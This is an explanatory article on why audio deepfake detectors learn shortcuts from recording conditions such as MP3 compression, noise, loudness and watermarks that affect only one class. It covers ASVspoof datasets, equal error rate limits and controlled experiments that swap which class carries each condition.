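# How Skewed Training Data Makes Audio Deepfake Detectors Fail

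## How speech spoofing detectors are trained and scored

Speech spoofing is the use of artificial speech to pass for a real person's voice. Text-to-speech software makes this speech from written words, and voice conversion software makes it by altering a recording of somebody else. When the target is a human listener, people usually call the result an audio deepfake. A spoofing detector is a program that estimates whether a human speaker produced a recording. Researchers often call the detector a countermeasure and genuine human speech bona fide.

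Speech spoofing detection grew out of automatic speaker verification, which checks a person's identity from their voice. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) gives telephone banking as the typical case, where a customer calls from any phone and an attacker can feed synthetic speech straight into the line. Detectors now have other uses, and *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) lists call centres, forensics, and work against telephone fraud and disinformation on social media. Many of these settings involve no speaker verification.

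Almost all current detectors learn from labelled examples of genuine and spoofed speech. If the two groups also differ in some incidental way, for instance because only one was MP3-compressed, a detector can learn that difference instead. Researchers call this fault a shortcut.

### From waveform to decision

The input is a waveform, a list of numbers (samples) that trace sound pressure over time. Most research data has 16,000 samples per second. Neural detectors usually need an input of fixed length, so developers crop long files and pad or repeat short ones. A common length is 64,600 samples, or about four seconds.

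The detector gives each recording a single number, the score. By convention, a higher score means that the recording is more likely genuine. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system then accepts every recording that scores above it and rejects the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts a recording that scores 1.7 and rejects one that scores −0.3.

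Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, write a detector's score as $s = h(g(x))$. The front end $g$ turns the waveform $x$ into features, which are short numerical descriptions of successive slices of the audio. The classifier $h$ reduces the features to the score $s$, and the detector labels the audio "genuine" if $s$ is above a threshold $\tau$.

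Training a neural detector means adjusting its parameters until its scores fit the labels. The developer runs batches of labelled files through the detector, and a loss function (usually cross-entropy) assigns a penalty to each wrong or uncertain answer. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and this repeats for a few dozen to a hundred passes through the data. Because spoofed files heavily outnumber genuine ones in most training sets, developers often give errors on genuine files more weight. Rubio and colleagues, for example, weight errors on genuine files at 0.9 and errors on spoofed files at 0.1. Developers use a separate development set to help pick the best version of the detector, and they report its results on an evaluation set that played no part in training. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so training pushes the detector to use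 any property of a recording that correlates with the label, whether or not it has to do with synthesis.

### The equal error rate

A detector can reject genuine speech, which is called a miss, or accept spoofed speech, which is called a false alarm. The term "false alarm" can be confusing because it treats genuine speech as the thing to detect. Raising the threshold for accepting speech as genuine produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and lowering it does the opposite. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false alarm rates are equal.

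Suppose a detector scores 1,000 genuine and 1,000 spoofed files, with these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Genuine files rejected | Spoofed files accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 (2%) | 110 (11%) |
| 0.5 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| 1.0 | 120 (12%) | 15 (1.5%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is 5%. It would stay the same if the test contained nine times as many spoofed files, because the false acceptance rate is a share of the spoofed files and the false rejection rate is a share of the genuine ones. Accuracy depends on the mix of classes, so in a test set that is 90% spoofed, a useless detector that rejects everything is 90% accurate.

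The EER says less about performance in use than it seems to. Take the same detector and 10,000 phone calls, of which 5% are spoofed. At the 0.5 threshold it rejects 475 of the 500 spoofed calls, but also 475 of the 9,500 genuine ones, so half of the callers it turns away are honest. The 5% is the figure that Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, assumed when they set the rules for the latest ASVspoof challenge. They made a weighted cost their main measure in place of the EER:

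$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \beta \cdot P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) + P_{\text{fa}}(\tau), \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{fa}}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

$P_{\text{miss}}$ and $P_{\text{fa}}$ are the two error rates, $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{fa}}$ are the costs of one error of each kind, and $\pi$ is the share of speech that is spoofed. If accepting a spoof is assigned ten times the cost of rejecting a genuine recording, and $\pi = 0.05$, then $\beta = 1.9$.

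Finding the EER threshold requires the correct labels, which a bank or a newsroom does not have. In the 2026 results paper, Wang and colleagues report that, among systems allowed to use outside training data, the one with the lowest detection cost at its own ideal threshold did no better at the threshold set in advance than a system that accepts or rejects everything. Its scores lay between 0 and 1, while the preset threshold assumed a different scale, and a simple rescaling of the scores largely fixed the problem. The EER depends only on how the files rank against each other, so it does not reveal this kind of fault.

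If scores carry no information about the label, the EER is about 50%, the same as tossing a coin. When the EER is above 50%, spoofed files tend to score higher than genuine ones. A system with an EER of 90% rejects 90% of genuine files and accepts 90% of spoofed ones at the equal-error threshold. Reversing every decision would cut both error rates to 10%. In general, reversing the decisions turns an EER of $e$ into $1 - e$.

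In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023), Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues added noise to only the genuine files in training and only the spoofed files in testing, and one of their detectors reached an EER of 99.98%. It separated the two classes almost perfectly but gave each the wrong label. With its decisions flipped, it would make about two errors in every 10,000 files of each class. However, a user without labeled files cannot tell that the decisions are reversed.

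### Recording conditions and the ASVspoof datasets

A codec pairs an encoder, which shrinks audio for sending or storage, with a decoder, which turns it back into a waveform, usually with some loss of detail. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with that of the background noise, in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. Loudness in LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale) is an average level adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies. Recordings have negative values, and one unit corresponds to one decibel. Mu-law encoding, an old telephone technique, compresses the amplitude range logarithmically before rounding each sample to one of about 256 levels, so quiet sounds get finer steps than loud ones.

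Most detectors train on data from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015. The organisers publish a dataset with each edition, and research teams compete on it. The three most recent datasets for synthetic and converted speech have very different sizes and mixtures:

| Dataset | Genuine files | Spoofed files | Spoofed per genuine | Attack algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 logical access, training | 2,580 | 22,800 | 8.8 | 6 |
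| 2019 logical access, development | 2,548 | 22,296 | 8.8 | 6 |
| 2019 logical access, evaluation | 7,355 | 63,882 | 8.7 | 13 |
| 2021 logical access, evaluation | 14,816 | 133,360 | 9.0 | 13 |
| 2021 deepfake, evaluation | 14,869 | 519,059 | 34.9 | over 100 |
| ASVspoof 5, training | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8.7 | 8 |
| ASVspoof 5, development | 31,334 | 109,616 | 3.5 | 8 |
| ASVspoof 5, evaluation (detection only) | 138,688 | 542,086 | 3.9 | 16 |

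"Logical access" is the organisers' name for attacks that go straight into the system as a digital signal, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. The 2019 logical access data comes from VCTK, a collection of English speech by 107 speakers recorded in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room built to suppress echoes. No speaker appears in more than one part of the dataset. Four text-to-speech and two voice conversion systems produced the spoofed training files. The evaluation set uses thirteen attack algorithms, two from training and eleven new, so it partly tests how well detectors generalise to unfamiliar synthesis methods. All of the audio is clean, with no added noise and no traces of compression or transmission.

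The 2021 edition changed that, but only in the test data. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants had to train on the clean 2019 files and were then tested on two new kinds of data. For the logical access test, the organisers sent genuine and spoofed speech through real telephone and internet calls, with codecs such as a-law (a close relative of mu-law), GSM, G.722 and Opus. The leading systems did better when the audio kept its full 16 kHz sampling rate than when it was cut to 8 kHz, which removes all sound above 4 kHz. For the deepfake test, the organisers encoded and decoded files with the media codecs MP3, M4A and Ogg, sometimes two in a row, and added speech from two voice conversion competitions with different source recordings.

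ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, replaced studio recordings with speech from volunteers who read audiobooks for LibriVox at home on their own equipment. The dataset includes almost 2,000 speakers. Its spoofed speech comes from 32 attack algorithms, none of them shared between the training, development and evaluation sets. Seven of the sixteen attacks in the evaluation set add distortion meant to fool a detector, a speaker verification system or both. Codecs again appear only in the evaluation data, on both genuine and spoofed files. One of them, Encodec, is a neural network, and its output can contain artefacts much like those of synthetic speech. Some participants therefore asked the organisers what should count as spoofed, a question that Wang and colleagues leave open in their 2026 paper.

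### Four families of detector

The oldest family of detectors still in regular use combines a statistical model with hand-designed features called linear frequency cepstral coefficients, or LFCCs. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) describes the standard recipe. Software cuts the audio into 20-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. Twenty filters, evenly spaced along the frequency axis, reduce these measurements to twenty energies. A logarithm and a further transform turn these into twenty coefficients that describe the broad shape of the spectrum. Adding how fast each coefficient changes, and how fast that rate changes, gives 60 numbers per window.

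A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) then describes how such 60-number vectors are distributed, as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The developer fits one model to genuine speech and another to spoofed speech. For a new file, the score is the average over its windows of

$$\log p(x_t \mid \text{genuine}) - \log p(x_t \mid \text{spoofed}),$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for window $t$. The order of the windows plays no role. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *DNN Filter Bank Cepstral Coefficients for Spoofing Detection*, still treated LFCCs as the state of the art to beat, and the 2021 challenge kept an LFCC-GMM detector among its baselines.

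The light convolutional neural network, or LCNN, often takes the same LFCCs but treats them as an image, with time along one side and the coefficients along the other. Small learned filters slide across this image and respond to local patterns, so the network can use how sounds follow one another. The network is "light" because its layers compare filter outputs in pairs and keep only the larger value. The Speech Technology Center, a Russian company, entered LCNNs in the 2019 challenge, and *STC Antispoofing Systems for the ASVspoof2019 Challenge* (2019) reports an EER of 1.86% on the logical access data.

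*AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) uses no hand-designed features. It feeds the raw waveform into a bank of 70 filters and a convolutional encoder, which produce a map of frequency against time. The network builds two graphs from this map, one whose nodes stand for frequency bands and one whose nodes stand for moments in time. Every node connects to every other, and an attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each connection. The network then merges the two graphs so that it can relate an oddity in one frequency band to an oddity at one moment. Two parallel branches process the merged graph, and the network uses the larger of their outputs at each position to compute the final score.

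AASIST has 297,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, and its best run reached an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 evaluation set. A version with 85,000 parameters reached 0.99%. In the same comparison, an LFCC-GMM detector had an EER of 3.50% and an LCNN detector on LFCCs had 1.92%. Small gaps between these scores may not reflect real differences between detectors, because results vary with the random starting point of training. AASIST averaged 1.13% over three runs that differed only in their starting point, and an earlier model by some of the same researchers ranged from 1.19% to 2.06%. Results also depend on implementation. Shim and colleagues measured 7.92% for their own LFCC-GMM detector on the same data.

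The newest family of detectors starts from a large network that other researchers have already trained on ordinary speech through self-supervised learning, which needs no labeled data. Wav2vec 2.0, for example, learns a detailed representation of speech by picking the correct content for masked parts of its input from a set of decoys. XLS-R is a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 128 languages, and detectors commonly use the size with about 300 million parameters. WavLM is a similar model. Developers attach a much smaller classifier to the network and usually fine-tune the whole system on genuine and spoofed examples.

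Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, replaced AASIST's filter bank with XLS-R and fine-tuned the result on the clean 2019 training set. When both versions were trained with the same random distortions of the audio, the switch to XLS-R lowered the EER from 7.65% to 0.82% on the 2021 telephone data and from 24.42% to 2.85% on the 2021 deepfake data. A much simpler classifier on top of XLS-R reached 1.19% and 4.38%, so most of the gain came from XLS-R. Tak and colleagues concede that the comparison with earlier systems is not fair, because XLS-R was pretrained on a huge amount of outside speech.

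Pre-trained front ends dominated the part of ASVspoof 5 that allowed them, but they did not make detectors accurate across datasets. After the challenge, Wang and colleagues asked the teams behind four of the five best systems to score files from other datasets. The four systems had EERs between 3.30% and 4.33% on ASVspoof 5 files, but between 16.27% and 26.63% on the 2019 logical access files, which are cleaner and contain older synthesis methods.

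## How a recording condition becomes a cue for real or fake

A detector may do well on one dataset and badly on the next for two different reasons. The new recordings may differ from the training recordings in a way that affects genuine and spoofed speech alike, for example because all the new ones went through a telephone network. Researchers call this a mismatch, or domain shift. The other possible reason is that the detector relied on a shortcut that no longer works on the new recordings.

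### The evidence in one codec

Suppose that 95% of the spoofed training files and 5% of the genuine ones went through MP3 compression. By Bayes' rule, finding signs of MP3 in a file multiplies the odds that it is fake by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{MP3}\mid\text{spoofed})}{P(\text{MP3}\mid\text{genuine})}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}=19$$

If the classes are equally common, the recording condition alone raises the odds of a fake from 1:1 to 19:1, a 95% chance, without any information about how the voice sounds. With 8.8 spoofed files per genuine one, as in the 2019 training set, it raises the odds from 8.8:1 to 167:1.

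A detector trained with cross-entropy in effect estimates the logarithm of these odds, which turns multiplication into addition. If codec and voice are independent within each class, the best score for the training data adds ln 19, or 2.94, towards "fake" for every MP3 file. A voice that favours "genuine" by ten to one subtracts 2.30, so the detector should still call the file fake, at odds of about 2:1. This is the correct answer given the training data, and a detector that ignored the codec would have a higher loss.

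The size of the effect depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A condition found in 60% of spoofed files and 40% of genuine ones multiplies the odds that a file is spoofed by 1.5, and ten independent conditions of that strength together multiply them by 58. A condition equally common in both classes leaves the odds unchanged, so it is useless as a cue.

Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, turn this into a check on datasets. They measure an irrelevant property of each file, such as its noise level, model how that property is distributed in each class, and take the log of the ratio of the file's likelihoods under the two models. Ideally, this number is 0 for every test file, and a classifier that uses only this property has an EER of 50%. They note that a dataset can fail the check when, for example, its two classes come from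 different sources or go through different processing pipelines.

### What happens when the condition moves

A simple model shows how much a shortcut can help and hurt. Let genuine and spoofed scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let the genuine mean lie $d$ points above the spoofed mean. The two error rates are equal at the threshold halfway between the means, so

$$\text{EER}=\Phi(-d/2),$$

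where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Say that synthesis traces alone give $d=3$, an EER of 6.7%. Now let every genuine training file and no spoofed one carry some condition, and let the detector learn to add 5 points for it. On test data with the same pattern, the means are 8 and 0, and the EER falls to 0.003%. A developer who fixes the threshold at this point sets it to 4. The same detector then meets four kinds of test set:

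| Test files with the condition | Genuine mean | Spoofed mean | EER | Genuine rejected at 4 | Spoofed accepted at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine only (intensified bias) | 8 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Spoofed only (inverted bias) | 3 | 5 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| None | 3 | 0 | 6.7% | 84% | 0.003% |
| All | 8 | 5 | 6.7% | 0.003% | 84% |

When only the spoofed files have the condition, $d$ is −2 and the detector does much worse than chance. When no test file has it, the EER returns to 6.7%, the same as without the shortcut. The genuine scores are all 5 points lower than in training, but the detector still ranks the test files by their synthesis traces, and the EER uses a new threshold of 1.5 that fits them. With the threshold of 4, the detector rejects 84% of genuine speakers.

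Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found this pattern in a real detector. They used the XLS-R and AASIST system that Tak and colleagues had trained on 2019 data, which had an EER of 0.21% on a large part of the 2019 evaluation set. They kept the threshold from that test and ran the system on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake clips from the internet. It rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, which alone would suggest a weakened but usable detector.

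Zhou and Wang also prove that any strictly increasing change to the scores, such as adding 5 to all of them, leaves the EER unchanged because the files keep their ranking. They therefore recommend reporting both the EER and the error rates at a threshold carried over from the training domain.

Moving the threshold back without labels is difficult. One method treats the top quarter of the scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as spoofed, then fits a new threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, this lowered the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. In a sample of the 2021 deepfake data, 96% of the files are spoofed, so the top quarter consisted mostly of fakes, and the adjusted detector accepted every file as genuine.

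### Telling a shortcut from a mismatch

Zhou and Wang's result does not show which of the two faults changed the scores. In-the-Wild differs from the 2019 data in many ways, and a mismatch that lowers every score looks the same as the loss of a shortcut. To separate the two faults, an experimenter has to control which class has the recording condition.

Sahidullah and colleagues do this and describe the resulting scores with a linear model:

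$$s=\mu+d\,y+\beta^{\text{gen}}\Delta^{\text{gen}}+\beta^{\text{spf}}\Delta^{\text{spf}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 for genuine files and 0 for spoofed ones, $\mu$ is the mean spoofed score when all the data had the same treatment, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. $\Delta^{\text{gen}}$ is 1 if the test file was treated differently from the genuine training files and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta^{\text{spf}}$ is the equivalent for the spoofed training files. In a mismatch, every test file has the same $\Delta$ values, so the $\beta$ terms shift both classes equally and the distance between them remains $d$. If the same class has the condition in training and test, the distance becomes $d+(\beta^{\text{spf}}-\beta^{\text{gen}})$. If one class has it in training and the other has it in test, the distance becomes $d-(\beta^{\text{spf}}-\beta^{\text{gen}})$. The difference in brackets is the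 5 points in the example above. When Sahidullah and colleagues used added noise as the condition, they measured EERs close to 0% if the same class had the noise in training and test, and close to 100% if the noise switched classes.

Some speech generators already create such a condition by adding a watermark, an inaudible signal that lets software recognise their output later. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two AASIST detectors on the 2019 data, one on the original files and the other on the same files with a watermark called PerTh added to every spoofed one. They trimmed the silence at the ends of the files, which raises all the error rates, and averaged the results over three training runs.

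| Test files with the watermark | EER, original training data | EER, spoofed training files watermarked |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| All | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The results of the detector trained on the original data change by a few points across the four tests, so the watermark does little harm by disturbing the sound. The large changes come from the watermark's association with the label in training. Errors at a fixed threshold are again more informative than the EER. When all test files carry the watermark, the detector trained with this association has an EER of 17.4%, but it labels 58% of the genuine recordings as fake, against 0.3% for the detector trained on the original data.

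The experiment also shows that the bell-curve model can underestimate the damage from a shortcut. In that model, the shortcut doesn't affect how well the detector uses synthesis traces, so the EER without any watermark should equal the clean detector's 13.8%. The measured EER was 31.2%. By the formula, $d$ on unmarked speech fell from about 2.2 to 1.0, so the watermark apparently replaced some of the other evidence the detector used, as well as adding to it.

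A commercial detector had the same fault in a milder form. When Müller and Debus added the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English clips, the share the detector labeled fake rose from 4% to 13%. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech from generators that add PerTh by default. But the detector still caught nearly all fakes after the watermark was removed. Müller and Debus attribute this to training at scale, which gave the detector real signs of synthesis to use in addition to the watermark.

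### The causal graph of Rubio and colleagues

Rubio and colleagues give the distinction between shortcut and mismatch a formal basis. They draw the making of a recording as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It starts with the mechanism $M$, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system, which determines whether the speech is genuine ($S$). Three things then shape the waveform:

- $Z$, the synthesis traces, are marks inherent in the way the speech was generated, such as phase irregularities from a vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform.
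- $C_d$, the pipeline artefacts, also come from $M$ but are incidental choices, such as odd pauses or scaling every file to the same peak level.
- $C_i$, the channel effects, include codecs and transmission lines. No arrow leads to them from $M$, so they are independent of the class.

If $\hat Z$ is the detector's internal representation of the waveform, an ideal detector satisfies

$$\hat Z \perp (C_d, C_i) \mid Z,$$

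which means that for any given synthesis traces, the representation carries no information about the pipeline or the channel. A detector has a shortcut when two conditions hold together. The artefact must be associated with the label in the training data ($C_d \not\perp S$), and the learned representation must encode the artefact beyond what follows from the synthesis traces ($\hat Z \not\perp C_d \mid Z$). A change in the distribution of $C_i$ alone is a mismatch.

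Comparing the real and fake classes file by file can show whether an artefact is associated with the label. To test whether the detector has encoded that association, the experimenter changes the artefact in the test files, leaves the synthesis traces alone, and checks whether errors rise. Rubio and colleagues keep the threshold fixed during this test, so a uniform shift in the scores counts against the detector.

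Whether a codec belongs in $C_d$ or $C_i$ depends on the dataset. It belongs in $C_i$ only if both classes received it equally, as they did in the 2021 telephone data. Rubio and colleagues found that codecs hurt differently trained detectors to a similar degree on that data, and attributed this to mismatch. But a team might take its genuine speech from an MP3 archive and save its synthetic speech uncompressed. The codec would then predict the label as well as any pipeline artefact, although the synthesis system did not cause it. The association would come from how the team assembled the dataset, and the graph has no node for that choice.

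Rubio and colleagues also assume that later processing can hide $Z$ but not change it. Strong noise may mask a faint vocoder trace, so a detector that fails on noisy speech may still have been relying on the right evidence. In their filtering test, removing everything between 0 and 2 kHz from both classes raised the detection cost of all five of their detectors. On the 2019 data, the increase was between 4 and 71 times the original cost, and the largest multiples were for detectors whose original cost was close to zero. They suspect the filter removed genuine synthesis traces, but the filtered speech was also unlike anything in training, so that mismatch could account for part of the increase. Their cleaner test changes only the silent parts of a recording, where there should be few traces to hide.

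Neural codecs such as Encodec strain the assumption further, because their synthesis-like artefacts can add something very close to $Z$ to a human voice.

Finally, a detector can encode a recording condition without using it. A large pre-trained network such as XLS-R may well represent a recording's codec while the small classifier behind it gives that information no weight. The interventions guard to some extent against mistaking encoding for use, since they measure changes in the detector's decisions.

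### Why networks favour easily learned cues

The odds calculation explains why a detector adds a recording condition to its evidence, but not why the watermark displaced the synthesis traces. Research on neural networks in general, nearly all of it on images and artificial data, offers several reasons.

The loss function is one reason a network that has learned a codec cue learns little else. If $m$ is the network's score in favour of the correct label, cross-entropy assigns the penalty $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and a file's effect on the network's parameters is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 for an undecided file, with $m=0$. Once a codec cue has brought the file to $m=5$, the factor is 0.007, about 75 times smaller, so the network learns other features from that file very slowly. This effect is called gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues,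 2020) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, strengthening one feature reduces a network's response to another. In a small demonstration from the paper, two groups of points were shifted just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network then ignored the points' vertical position, and neither longer training nor common forms of regularisation changed that.

How quickly a network learns a cue therefore matters as much as how reliable the cue is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. Each image had a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photo of a car or truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photos made no difference.

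Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, one feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and another 85% of the time, but the second had 64 times the amplitude. Networks relied on the second feature more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images, a larger object had the same advantage over a smaller one. The study did not test sound, but by analogy, added noise or compression that affects every moment of a recording should be highly available, and a slight vocoder irregularity much less so.

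They found linear models relatively unbiased, which seems to conflict with the results in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label, a second input, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and the other 298 inputs were pure noise. The model could have reached zero loss with the perfect input alone. It fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of examples.

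Long training on cross-entropy drives a linear model towards the smallest weights that still give every training example a minimum margin. A shortcut with large input values needs only a small weight to produce a large margin, so the model relies on it for most examples and memorises the exceptions from their noise. The data of Hermann and colleagues had no noise inputs to memorise from, which probably explains why their result differs from that of Puli and colleagues. Recordings contain a lot of such irrelevant detail, so the result of Puli and colleagues is more worrying for speech.

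Researchers still disagree about what makes a cue "simple". *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on the shape of the decision boundary, frequency, the number of parameters needed and the length of the shortest description, and suggests that they mostly agree in practice. In Paren's experiments on artificial bit strings, Transformers, the kind of network inside XLS-R, handled noisy features better than fully connected networks but had more trouble learning complex ones. The Transformers were also about 35 times larger and trained with different settings, so their design may not be the only cause of these differences.

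Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. They treat learning as compression, with a total cost in bits of

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the model $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the number of bits per example that the model wastes through imperfect predictions. In the MP3 example, with equal classes, a detector that looks only at the codec wastes 0.29 bits per file compared with a perfect one. If a near-perfect detector of synthesis traces takes 5,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper choice at about 17,500 files. On altered images of handwritten digits, the predicted switching points correlated with the measured ones at 0.976. More data did not always help, because with enough of it networks also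 learned complicated cues that held only in particular training environments.

If all of the spoofed files and none of the genuine ones carry a recording condition, the condition alone predicts every label, so $D(p)$ is zero for a detector that uses only the condition. Adding more files with the same bias then never makes the synthesis traces worth learning.

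## What happens when only one class is compressed, made noisy or changed in loudness

Codecs, background hiss and differences in recording level are far more common than watermarks, and any of them can affect only one class of a dataset. In 2023, Shim and colleagues tested five such conditions by altering one class at a time in the clean 2019 logical access data and retraining their detectors on each altered copy. The same four researchers later extended the experiments in a journal article, with Sahidullah as first author.

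They liken the method to the investigation of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic for audiences in Berlin in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to his trainer's involuntary body language. Watching Hans answer correctly could not reveal this, because the trainer knew the answers. Similarly, a low EER cannot show whether a detector relies on a condition such as compression when that condition is correlated with the label, so the experimenter has to vary the two independently.

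### The experimental design

Shim and colleagues divide the data into four groups: genuine training files, spoofed training files, genuine test files and spoofed test files. In each experiment they alter every file in a group or none. The development files get the same treatment as the training files, so development results give no warning of the bias. The untouched data serves as the baseline, and there are four biased arrangements:

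| Arrangement | Class altered in training | Class altered in test |
|---|---|---|
| Intensified, genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Intensified, spoofed | Spoofed | Spoofed |
| Inverted, genuine to spoofed | Genuine | Spoofed |
| Inverted, spoofed to genuine | Spoofed | Genuine |

If an intensified test and an inverted test alter the same class in training, they use the same training data, so any difference between their EERs must come from the test files.

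The researchers hold everything else constant. The number of files, the labels, the speakers and the attack algorithms match the original data. Each detector keeps its architecture, loss function, optimiser, number of training passes, batch size and rule for choosing the best version, and one person runs all of its experiments in the same computing environment. The researchers also save the altered files in the original 16-bit FLAC format, which is lossless, so a detector cannot use the file type to tell the classes apart.

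The 2023 paper reports results for an LFCC-GMM detector, an LCNN on LFCCs and the 85,000-parameter version of AASIST. The figures for the LCNN and AASIST are identical in every row of its results table, so the paper effectively has two sets of results, one for the GMM and one for a neural detector.

### The five alterations and the marks they leave

Shim and colleagues encoded each file as an MP3 at a random bit rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second, then decoded it. The original recordings use 16,000 samples of 16 bits per second, which is also 256 kilobits, so the MP3s ranged from a sixteenth of the original data rate to the full rate. An MP3 encoder saves space by reducing precision where the ear is unlikely to notice. At low rates it discards the highest frequencies and leaves gaps in the spectrum that come and go, which can make speech sound watery. At high rates most listeners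 would notice no difference. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that MP3 compression significantly impaired detectors even though perceived quality stayed high across compression levels. MP3 encoding also tends to add tens of milliseconds of silence at the start of a file, and Shim and colleagues do not report whether they removed it.

White noise has equal power at all frequencies and sounds like a steady hiss. The researchers gave each file a random signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 30 dB. At 30 dB the speech has a thousand times the power of the noise, so the hiss is faint. It still fills the pauses and the upper frequencies, where speech has little energy. The 2019 recordings come from a very quiet room, which makes the change easier to detect.

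Loudness normalisation multiplies every sample in a file by the same number, so it doesn't change the shape of the spectrum, the timing or the ratio of speech to background. Shim and colleagues chose the target level of each file at random between −31 and −13 LUFS, a range of 18 dB, so the loudest files have about eight times the amplitude of the quietest. A single file at −20 LUFS would not look odd, and the change is visible only in the spread of levels across the whole class.

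Non-speech zeroing divides a recording into 25-millisecond frames, marks the low-energy ones as non-speech, and sets a chosen proportion of those to exactly zero. A listener hears the background drop out between words. The zeroed frames have no energy at any frequency, whereas a microphone picks up some noise even in a silent room. Shim and colleagues included this alteration because earlier studies had found that pauses differ between the genuine and spoofed files of the 2019 data.

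The last alteration is mu-law encoding followed by decoding, which has no random setting and so treats every file the same way. It rounds loud sounds more coarsely, which adds slight noise that rises and falls with the loudness of the voice. It also leaves the file with only a couple of hundred different sample values, out of the 65,536 that 16 bits allow, a change that is invisible in a spectrum. Researchers had already examined the distribution of sample values as a possible shortcut in spoofing data.

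Developers commonly apply alterations like these to training data to make detectors more robust. The alterations create a shortcut here because they affect only one class.

### Results when the bias holds and when it switches classes

The GMM had an EER of 7.92% on the original data. Its EERs (%) in the biased arrangements were:

| Alteration | Intensified, genuine | Intensified, spoofed | Inverted, genuine to spoofed | Inverted, spoofed to genuine |
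|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.99 | 97.85 |
| White noise | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Loudness | 7.61 | 7.83 | 8.44 | 9.00 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 2.40 | 0.57 | 81.67 | 90.53 |
| Mu-law encoding | 0.41 | 0.38 | 78.79 | 82.02 |

The neural detector started from 1.39%:

| Alteration | Intensified, genuine | Intensified, spoofed | Inverted, genuine to spoofed | Inverted, spoofed to genuine |
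|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.01 | 0.01 | 94.00 | 99.93 |
| White noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Loudness | 1.60 | 0.66 | 20.66 | 23.86 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 1.06 | 0.38 | 3.52 | 35.67 |
| Mu-law encoding | 0.80 | 0.25 | 48.54 | 41.98 |

Noise had the largest effect, and both detectors mislabelled nearly every file when the bias was inverted. The spoofed files came from the same generators as before, and noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 or 30 dB should not hide all of their synthesis traces. But both detectors ranked nearly every file by whether it was noisy. Even faint noise was enough to cause this, since about a third of the noisy files had a ratio above 20 dB.

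MP3 compression came close to the same extremes. The bit rates were spread evenly over the range, so more than half of the compressed files kept at least half of the original data rate. Even these lightly compressed files must contain a trace that the GMM can detect, or it could not have misclassified almost every file. The experiment cannot show whether that trace is in the spectrum or is something more trivial, such as extra silence at the start.

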